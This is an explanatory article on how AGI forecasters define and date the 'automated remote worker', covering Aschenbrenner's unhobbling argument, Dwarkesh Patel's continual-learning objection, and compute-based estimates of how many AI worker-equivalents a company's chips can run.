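# The Automated Remote Worker in AGI Timeline Scenarios and Takeoff Models

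## What forecasters mean by an automated remote worker

An automated remote worker is an AI system that can do the job of a person who works entirely through a computer, reading documents, writing code or reports, joining calls and answering messages. Since about 2023, forecasters have often predicted when some version of this system will arrive, because the older target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means different things to different people. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or whether it includes physical work.

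The main works are these:

- 2023: Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, models how AI capabilities rise with computing power.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by a former OpenAI employee, extrapolates trends in chips and algorithms.
- 2025: GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, models how automating AI research would affect the pace of AI progress.
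- April 2025: AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain.
- April 2025: Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, sets out reasons to expect later dates.
- December 2025: AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the calculations behind AI 2027 with a single simulation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since published *AI 2040*, which episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) mentions in passing.

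### Why a worker at a screen

Forecasters focus on remote work because software that handles text and images has improved much faster than machines that handle objects. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* starts from this gap and examines what would happen if AI took over only remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sets the same limit in his description of "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes him as saying that it has every interface "available to a human working virtually", including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access.

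Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that AI could do the work of AI researchers before it can do physical tasks. These researchers read papers, think up experiments, code them and interpret the results, all on a computer.

The other attraction is that employers already know how to bring on a remote worker. They create accounts, share documents, make introductions on Slack (a workplace messaging service) and assign a project. Aschenbrenner expects an AI that fits this routine to spread more easily than earlier AI tools, which require firms to change how they work. The analogy also lets forecasters use wages, working weeks and headcounts to express a quantity of AI as a number of people. However, an AI's ability to work through a computer doesn't establish whether its labor comes in person-sized units.

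### How much work passes through a screen

The usual estimate of how many jobs can be done remotely comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, the economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified almost 1,000 US occupations using O*NET, a database of survey answers about jobs, sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They ruled out an occupation if it met any one of 15 conditions, such as the average worker using email less than once a month, most workers being outdoors every day, or operating vehicles being very important to the job. They classified the remaining occupations as work that people can do at home.

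The occupations that passed made up 37 percent of US jobs. Because these jobs tend to pay well, they accounted for 46 percent of US wages, assuming the same hours in every occupation. The share of jobs that passed was 100 percent in computer and mathematical occupations, 65 percent in office and administrative support, 28 percent in sales, and zero in construction.

Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound because they exclude jobs with features that rule out working from home, but not jobs with features that only make it awkward. They count 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying teachers would lower the 37 percent by about six points. In 2018, less than a quarter of full-time workers did any work from home on an average day. In countries where income per head is below a third of the US level, the share of jobs that can be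 done from home is perhaps half as large.

Forecasters have nonetheless used the wage figure to put a dollar value on the milestone. Erdil combines the 46 percent with labor's share of US output, about 60 percent, and estimates that jobs people could do remotely pay $7.4 trillion a year in wages.

Dingel and Neiman asked whether workers could stay home during a lockdown, though, which is an odd test for software. Epoch AI returned to the O*NET data and used the language model GPT-4o to label each task, with a person checking a small sample. It found that 34 percent of tasks could be done remotely. Yet only about 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and looking at only the top three raised that to just 18 percent. These shares may be lower than Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent partly because Dingel and Neiman weight occupations by how many people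 hold them. Epoch AI's own explanation is that the pandemic temporarily changed people's standards for adequate remote service. Teaching by video call is the obvious example. If the task-level count is more accurate, an AI that works only through a screen could take over few whole occupations but parts of a great many.

### Timelines, takeoff and compute

These forecasts usually cover both timelines and takeoff. Timelines concern when AI will reach a milestone. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, though the word can also mean the speed of that change.

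Forecasters measure takeoff from different starting points. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, start from the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Davidson starts earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he measures from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Two forecasters can therefore give different takeoff speeds while agreeing on how AI will progress. A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's scenario to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but terrifying.

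Both halves depend on computing power, or compute. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs it afterwards. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Processing each token takes some compute, so a given stock of chips can produce a limited number of tokens an hour. With an estimate of how many tokens an hour a person "thinks", forecasters can convert that stock into an equivalent number of people.

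Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing power to train its next model, and also finds methods that need only a tenth of the computation for the same result. Its effective compute has risen a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a factor of ten). Aschenbrenner estimates that physical computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an OOM a year, or slightly more than threefold, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency is especially important in these forecasts because researchers can improve it without waiting for more chips to be made, as long as they have enough for their experiments.

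### Four things that go by one name

Forecasters use "remote worker" and its near-synonyms to mean at least four different things, so a date predicted for one does not apply to the others.

In the simplest sense, an automated remote worker is a product that a firm can hire. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker joins a company, goes through onboarding "like a new human hire", messages colleagues, uses the company's software and can work independently for the equivalent of weeks to finish a big project. Under this definition, the product's packaging matters as much as its intelligence. The blogger Miessler, in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, had been waiting for something that an ordinary user could install and treat as a knowledge worker. Miessler was 85 percent sure that Anthropic's Claude Tag had met this definition of AGI because of how it fits into a workplace, even though it had no new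 model behind it.

In one sense, an automated remote worker is any AI as capable as a typical remote employee, whether or not anyone can buy it. Forecasters need this sense for counting. When Aschenbrenner writes of 100 million "human-equivalents", each one is one person's worth of thinking. A company can have such an AI long before it sells one. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its strongest systems to itself while they do much of its own work, and the public has nothing comparable.

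Erdil tries to forecast the date of a much stricter milestone, the full automation of remote work. The AI Futures Project uses a similar standard to define an AI that matches top human experts. Such an AI, if it appeared today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do them all at once. The group defines superintelligence by the same 95 percent of jobs, done to a far higher standard. In his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson's target is AI that could readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks.

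The definitions from Davidson and the AI Futures Project describe what an AI could do. Erdil instead estimates his date from revenue, as the year when spending on AI reaches roughly what the world now pays people for remotable work. A very capable AI that few firms had adopted would meet the AI Futures Project's definition but fall far short of Erdil's threshold.

The last definition is an AI that does the work of an AI researcher, which is one remote job among hundreds. Aschenbrenner defines AGI this way, as a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". The blog Planned Obsolescence offers a thought experiment in which the leading AI company fires all its technical staff. If the company's technical progress slows by less than 25 percent, AI has fully automated AI research. According to the same post, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median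 forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

An AI that can do all remote work can't arrive before one that can do AI research, because AI research is remote work. The AI researcher could arrive first, since it need not be good at other remote jobs, such as selling insurance. AI 2027 describes a gap of this kind. OpenBrain has superhuman coders in March 2027, and by June most of its human staff can no longer contribute usefully. The chapter "The Cheap Remote Worker" is not set until July, when the company releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. By October AI does 25 percent of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, so full automation of remote work is still some way off.

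Erdil doubts that the milestones would spread out like this. He argues that real workplaces are messy and that researchers deal with much more than writing code and reasoning about experiments. He concludes that automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. If he is right, there would be no period when AI has transformed AI companies but not most other offices.

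### The argument in four steps

The forecasts with early dates share an argument, which Aschenbrenner sets out at length:

1. AI models become agents that can work at a computer for weeks without supervision.
2. AI companies have enough chips to run millions of copies of them.
3. The copies do AI research.
4. Research accelerates and produces better AI, which accelerates research again.

Aschenbrenner expected tens of millions of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, by 2027. He estimated that they could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. He argues that a workforce of that size could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. AI 2027 makes the same argument with 300,000 copies of its best model in September 2027, each running at about 50 times human speed, so the argument does not depend on the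 figure of 100 million.

Each step calls for a different kind of evidence. The prediction about agents extrapolates from what models can already do, and anyone can check it as new models come out. The number of copies is calculated by converting tokens into human thought, so it is only as accurate as the conversion rate. Whether the copies can do AI research depends on what the job consists of. Aschenbrenner calls it "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things" and notes that some of the field's largest advances were simple tweaks. Erdil thinks the job is much harder to automate than Aschenbrenner suggests.

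If progress needs chips for experiments as well as ideas, a hundred million automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for the same machines, which would limit the acceleration. Aschenbrenner lists this bottleneck, along with the need for human help and the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but judges that none is certain to slow progress. Erdil gives far more weight to the shortages of experiment compute and real-world data.

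The meaning of "worker" also shifts over the course of Aschenbrenner's argument. The agent that develops from today's chatbots is a product for firms to hire. The millions of copies are counted in units of typical human thinking. The copies that speed up AI progress have to be good AI researchers. He expects full automation to come last, after these automated researchers solve the remaining obstacles to it, including robotics.

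Each of these shifts needs its own support. An agent that handles invoices well enough for firms to buy it could sell in enormous numbers, but 100 million copies of it could not do the work of a research lab. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this when he tells readers not to picture 100 million "junior software engineer interns", which he expects to arrive earlier. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how capable the present generation of chatbots can become as agents, and on how much has to change to get there.

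## The argument that small fixes turn chatbots into remote workers

When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, the best chatbots could pass school exams and write short programs, but nobody could give them a whole job to do unsupervised. The essay's opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, treats this gap as fairly superficial. It argues that bigger computers and better algorithms would make the models smarter, and that some simple changes, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", would let them apply intelligence they already had. Given all these improvements, he found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

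### From trend lines to 2027

Aschenbrenner's calculation starts with the period from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). Using Epoch AI's estimates, he says training compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, or roughly 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He credits better algorithms with another 1 to 2. His evidence for the algorithms is partly indirect, because AI companies had stopped publishing their methods. In image recognition, where most research was public, the compute needed to reach a given score fell about a hundredfold every four years. OpenAI also charged about the same for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3, even though GPT-4 was vastly better.

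He then extends both trends to the end of 2027. He considers two more OOMs of compute very likely, and a third plausible if a company builds a cluster costing $100 billion or more. For algorithms he projects 1 to 3 OOMs, with 2 as his best guess. The total is 3 to 6 OOMs, and he settles on about 5, a 100,000-fold increase. Half an OOM a year from each trend would add up to only 4 over four years, so reaching 5 would require at least one of them to speed up.

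He then translates OOMs into ability by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He expects a similar amount of growth to carry models about as far again, past PhDs and the best experts in a field. He admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but his forecast relies heavily on the comparison. The comparison of GPT-4 to a high schooler rests mostly on tests such as the SAT, where everything a student needs is either on the page or already in their head. But GPT-4 could not practice something one day and be better at it the next, as even a preschooler can, and we can't tell from a graph of compute when models will be able to.

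Aschenbrenner said that his error bars were large, and he worried most about data. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a widely used dump of the internet holds only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He saw a real chance that a shortage of data would stall progress, but guessed that the labs would find ways for models to learn more from less text. He also thought that if AGI didn't arrive in the 2020s, it was unlikely to be just a few years late, because companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion only once.

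### The three missing ingredients

Unhobbling adds to the 5 OOMs. Aschenbrenner compares early language models to a person who has to answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Researchers then began asking models to reason step by step, which improved their answers without any new training. He also cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned a raw predictor of internet text into ChatGPT by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Another of his examples is scaffolding, which is software that calls a model repeatedly and passes its work from one step to the next. Scaffolding raised GPT-4's success on a set of real programming tasks from about 2 percent to between 14 and 23 percent.

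Aschenbrenner thought that three more changes of this kind would turn a chatbot into a coworker.

He calls one of them the onboarding problem. GPT-4 was like a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not read the company's documents or met the team. A model with a long enough context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) could read the company's documents on arrival. Context windows had already grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and grammar materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini learned to translate into it about as well as a person could from the same materials.

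Another ingredient is the ability to think for a long time. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week contains 240,000 tokens of thought. He uses this rate to convert the length of a model's reasoning into working time:

| Tokens a model can use coherently | Equivalent time for a person | Increase over ChatGPT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
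| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

The table is meant to show that a model could do much more by using more tokens, without getting any smarter per token. A person can do far more in three months than in three minutes with the same brain, and Aschenbrenner thought the same could be true of models. This only works if the millionth token is about as useful as the hundredth. In 2024 it wasn't, and he notes that models left to themselves strayed from the task or got stuck. He suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts) might fix this. But the training he describes in a footnote sounds like more than a small fix. He writes that long projects will need "a new kind of training",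 because the internet contains very few records of everything a person thought during a month of work.

Aschenbrenner estimates the benefit of longer thinking from a 2021 result about the board game Hex, where using 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute to choose moves had about the same effect as 1 OOM more training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would match about 3 OOMs more training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But a Hex player can see the whole board and a program can tell who won, which is true of few office projects that last months.

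The remaining ingredient is using a computer, which Aschenbrenner considered the most straightforward of the three to solve. ChatGPT could only exchange text with its users, but he expected models that handle images as well as text to learn general computer use "in one fell swoop", including video calls, email and a firm's own software. He thought that with all three in place, a base model not much better than GPT-4 might be enough for the drop-in remote worker.

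### What the evidence for unhobbling measured

Aschenbrenner supports his case with two sets of numbers. One comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey he credits to Epoch AI, where one of its authors worked. According to his summary, the survey found gains on many benchmarks equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute.

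Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. They add a technique such as web browsing to a model trained with an amount of compute C and record its score. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′ divided by C. In one case, a fairly small model wrote 100 solutions to each math problem and a specially trained copy picked the best. It beat a model trained with 26 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 26.

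Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. This is good evidence that small changes can greatly improve a finished model at some tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the changes together would make a model able to do an employee's job, since many of the techniques help with only one kind of task. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. Training on human instructions and ratings had a gain of more than 3,900 when people judged how well the model followed instructions, but no gain on many other language tests.

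The measure also easily overstates a technique's effect when extra training barely raises a score, because any technique that does raise it then looks enormously effective. An extrapolation for one math benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues warn that some of these results look implausibly high.

The scale mostly doesn't work for agents. A raw language model can't browse the web or run a program however much compute goes into it, so there is no C′. Davidson and colleagues say that comparing an agent with a larger raw model is not appropriate, and that they had little data for comparing agent designs with one another. They also suspect that techniques aimed at the same task bring diminishing returns, in which case their gains can't simply be multiplied together.

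Aschenbrenner judges the gains from unhobbling to be roughly similar in size to those from compute, though he concedes that the two are hard to place on the same scale. He may be right about the changes that produced ChatGPT. But his forecast depends on the move from chatbot to agent, and the survey is not enough to establish whether his estimate holds there.

His other set of numbers looks more relevant because it comes from agents. He reports that GPT-4's success on tasks set by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, rose from 5 percent for the raw model to 20 percent for the version OpenAI first released, and then to nearly 40 percent, all with the same base model. The 195 tasks in METR (2024) were moderately easy and included building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one, and answering hard science questions with the help of a browser.

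In METR's breakdown of the improvement, the raw model succeeded 5 percent of the time in a basic agent program. OpenAI's June 2023 version reached 30 percent in the same program. METR then rewrote the prompts, added better tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

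So most of the rise came from turning a raw text predictor into something that follows instructions, which companies had already done when Aschenbrenner wrote. The part that resembles his next step, building an agent around a competent chatbot, added at most 8 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and it had tried only some of the obvious techniques, without full access to GPT-4. It had also spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model, which may exaggerate the gain from making it follow instructions.

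METR's agents could use up to 500,000 tokens on each task, though much of that went to rereading earlier text, leaving far fewer for new thinking. Their success had leveled off by that limit, so these agents could not use more tokens to finish more work. Aschenbrenner's claim that training could produce models that think coherently for months was a reasonable guess in mid-2024, but METR's results gave it little support.

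### Reading the files and learning the job

In June, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published what became the best-known objection to this view. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These were short tasks with text as input and output, which should have suited the models, but he rated their work 5 out of 10. It bothered him more that the models never improved, while his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

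Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, they leave, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying to play. No student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. A user who keeps rewriting a prompt is in the teacher's position. Models do pick up a person's preferences within a session, but they lose them when it ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarized long sessions, and Patel found that it sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

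Patel is mainly disputing the onboarding ingredient. Aschenbrenner thinks a new hire becomes useful after a month by absorbing context, while Patel thinks it happens by practicing, failing and adjusting. A long context window only helps with absorbing context. Aschenbrenner had already listed long-term memory among the things models lack, and had remarked in a footnote that they have no equivalent of the way people turn a textbook into lasting skill. But he treats that as part of the data problem and doesn't include it among the three things a chatbot needs to become a coworker.

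Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even after companies had collected more data on each job. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

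Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of this but thought the difference was one of degree. People at work notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is a lot like reinforcement learning. AI models were worse at judging their own results and needed many more examples to learn, but both weaknesses were shrinking. He also doubted that learning was usually the obstacle. In software engineering, models at the time did worse than a person with three hours to spend, mostly because they got confused or were bad at acting as agents.

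A co-author of AI 2027 replied that the dates were closer than they looked. Once AI could do the coding at AI companies, research would speed up so much that a discovery that seems as far off as 2032 would arrive within the same year. Until then, companies could retrain their models every week, and later every day, on records of real work. Patel (2025) answered this line of argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century.

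The same essay challenges the idea that models already have the abilities and only need them released. By late 2025, AI companies were buying large numbers of practice environments, simulated tasks with automatic scoring, to teach models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A new employee doesn't need a special course for every program they might use. If a model does, the training is adding skills it lacked, so "unhobbling" is a misleading name for it, and the cost grows with the number of different jobs.

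Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to train them separately for each task. The next lab prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task is different too.

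One decent answer came from a reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast, who pointed to Claude Code. It took serious engineering to build, and without it a skeptic looking at a chat window could have wrongly concluded that the models were useless for coding. Models may prove similarly useful in other jobs once someone builds the tools, though the same reader thought Claude Code would be useless as an autonomous employee. Another reader suggested that practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn, and proposed testing whether models with more of this practice pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once they are in use. That is probably the most useful question in the dispute. If these models do learn faster, the expensive training is a route to Aschenbrenner's worker; otherwise, companies will be automating one task after another for a long time.

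### What has arrived since 2024

Long reasoning was the first of these fixes to arrive. In September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method with its R1 model in January 2025. Even Patel was impressed by the next models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which broke problems into parts and corrected themselves when an approach wasn't working.

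Aschenbrenner guessed the right method but underestimated how much of it would be needed. Patel cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord suggesting that this kind of training would need about a million times more compute to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who describes billions of dollars going to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and worked examples.

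In November 2026, METR reported that public models could succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At 100 tokens a minute, that is about 160,000 tokens of human thought, which reaches the workweek row of Aschenbrenner's table. But the ability is uneven across tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The post's analysis of METR's tasks found that simple, measurable properties did not explain the pattern well.

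A rough form of computer use also arrived within months. Anthropic released a test version in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with an agent called Operator in January 2025. Patel still called such agents "pretty bad" that June. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect reliable agents by the end of 2026 that could do a person's taxes by going through their email, shopping orders and messages.

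Patel doubted it for practical reasons. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each lesson is slow and expensive, and processing images adds to the expense. The internet is full of text to learn from but has no comparable supply of recordings of people using computers. Companies bought practice environments later in 2025 to make up for that shortage. So computer use has required a lot of separate training, although Aschenbrenner expected it to be the easy fix. Douglas and Bricken's deadline is the end of this month, and the date by which Patel gave even odds on the taxes is still two years away.

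Onboarding has progressed the least. Million-token context windows existed before Aschenbrenner wrote, and products have since added a form of memory. Since April 2025, for example, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations. This helps with facts and preferences, but it does not give the model continual learning, the ability to get better at a skill with use. Researchers disagreed about how hard that would be to add. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's concern. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems", and Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

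Patel expected more gradual progress. He thought a company would release a feature called continual learning in 2026 and that it would be a real advance, but that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he was still discussing how AI would change once models accumulate experience from one session to the next. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the solution lies partly outside today's language models. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

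Solving continual learning would create a new problem for employers and AI companies. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (scychan, 2025) points out that many methods for testing and aligning a model rely on it staying the same afterwards. An automated worker that changes every week would therefore need weekly checks.

Whether a drop-in worker has followed depends on which part of Aschenbrenner's description matters most. In an October 2025 interview, which Willison quotes in *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed thinking of an agent as an employee or intern. Asked, in effect, whether anyone would give that person's work to Claude or OpenAI's Codex, he answered that "of course they can't" do it yet. He thought the promised "year of agents" would take more like a decade. That judgment is more than a year old, and models have improved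 a great deal since. Patel himself moved to much earlier dates in November 2026.

Miessler judged Claude Tag by how well it fits into an office, which is only half of the idea of a remote worker. The worker must also handle long projects alone and know the company as an experienced employee would. Agents now come close to handling long projects alone in software, where they can check their work with tests. For jobs that people learn mostly by doing them, agents still lack the ability to learn on the job, which Aschenbrenner left off his list of three. His forecast runs until the end of 2027.

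## Counting AI workers from a stock of chips

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips will support. Forecasters disagree widely about how many workers those copies amount to, with estimates for OpenAI in 2025 ranging from about a hundred thousand to more than a hundred million. Most of the disagreement is about how many tokens it takes to do a day of human work, because forecasters know far less about that than about chips.

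### The formula and its inputs

The calculation is a single division:

**worker-equivalents = tokens the AI produces in a day ÷ tokens that stand for one person's working day**

A worker-equivalent is AI output equal to one person's work over the same period, on tasks the AI can do. *Counting AGIs*, a post from November 2024, uses a more general count, dividing the available compute by the compute needed to run one AGI. It notes that 100 million AGIs as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

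Three inputs determine how many tokens the AI produces:

- **Chips.** Forecasters usually count in H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the speed of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.
- **Utilization.** This is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory, so the share can be as low as 5 percent.
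- **Computation per token.** A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. The same chips therefore produce fewer tokens with a larger model.

The remaining input is the human thinking rate. People don't think in tokens, so forecasters have to infer a rate from inner speech, the time people take to complete a task, or guesses about how much computation the brain does.

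The count also depends on how many hours a worker is assumed to work. An AI that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Some forecasters count AI workers that run nonstop and others count workers that keep ordinary hours, so their counts can differ by a factor of three or four even if they agree about the technology.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

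Aschenbrenner works out his figure in a footnote, and he uses prices to avoid estimating utilization or computation per token. He expected companies to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027. (The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has about a third of its computing power.) An A100 cost about $1 an hour, and OpenAI charged about 3 cents for a thousand tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. He assumes that each chip produces a dollar's worth of tokens an hour. The rest is arithmetic, taking "tens of millions" to mean 30 million:

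1. 30 million chips at 33,000 tokens an hour produce about 1 trillion tokens an hour.
2. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 tokens an hour.
3. Dividing 1 trillion by 6,000 gives about 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million.
4. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

These researchers work "day and night", so in 40-hour weeks they would amount to about 420 million people.

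The estimate is weak because it applies a 2024 price to a 2027 model. Aschenbrenner defended this using the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result about how large a model to train on a given budget. Under these laws, a hundredfold increase in effective compute calls for a model ten times as large, which costs ten times as much to run. But he attributed half of the growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude, to better algorithms. If those algorithms also make a model ten times cheaper to run, the running cost stays the same. He had some evidence for this, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the cost within about a year of GPT-4's release.

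A company can also run fewer, faster copies, which helps when one step of a project has to wait for another. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k² times faster can replace k³ copies. If k is 5, the company replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast, and loses four fifths of its total output. Assuming the copies already run at about 5 times human speed, Aschenbrenner concludes that the company could instead run about 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed.

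That figure seems too high on his own assumptions. A million copies at 100 times human speed do as much thinking as 100 million people, which is what the company had before it traded any copies for speed. The mistake seems to come from treating 100 million units of human thinking as 100 million copies. At 5 times human speed, 20 million copies would do that much thinking, and exchanging them for faster copies at 125 to 1 leaves 160,000. Aschenbrenner would probably consider the difference minor, because he offers the numbers only as a plausibility check and expected the automated researchers to make themselves 10 or 100 times faster early on.

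### Epoch AI's 7 million workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied the calculation to a real company, OpenAI. Using reporting by The Information, it estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models for users. At full speed, these chips could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI assumed utilization of 5 to 30 percent and arrived at about 10²⁵ operations a day.

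OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, so Epoch AI guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. That implies 100 to 600 billion operations per token and 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI checked this range against usage. ChatGPT's users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's growth rate that would have reached about 4 billion by September. If the average message involves 4,000 tokens, and developers who pay for direct access add a quarter to that, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the estimate for OpenAI is at least believable.

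Epoch AI started from a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this figure gives 80 million workers. Aschenbrenner also estimates a person's thinking at 240,000 tokens, but for a whole week.

Epoch AI didn't trust this number, because a token from GPT-5 may not be worth the same as a token of human thought. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would need, but it may need many more for other work. So Epoch AI also used METR's software tasks, for which METR had recorded how long skilled people take. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives OpenAI 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

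The two methods together produced a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom. Better information about OpenAI's chips would narrow it only a little, because Epoch AI's interval for the number of chips, 800,000 to 1.4 million, already spans less than a factor of two.

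### How AI 2027 counts copies

AI 2027 begins its count of workers with computer memory. For each token a model produces, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a cache of the conversation so far. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read this data, often limits output more than arithmetic does. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) likewise argues that comparisons of AI hardware should include memory and communication between chips.

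In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) works through an example with a hypothetical chip that the leading company designs for itself by 2027. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and Dean sets aside a little under 2 for other purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes can hold the caches of 440 conversations, each about 20,000 tokens long.

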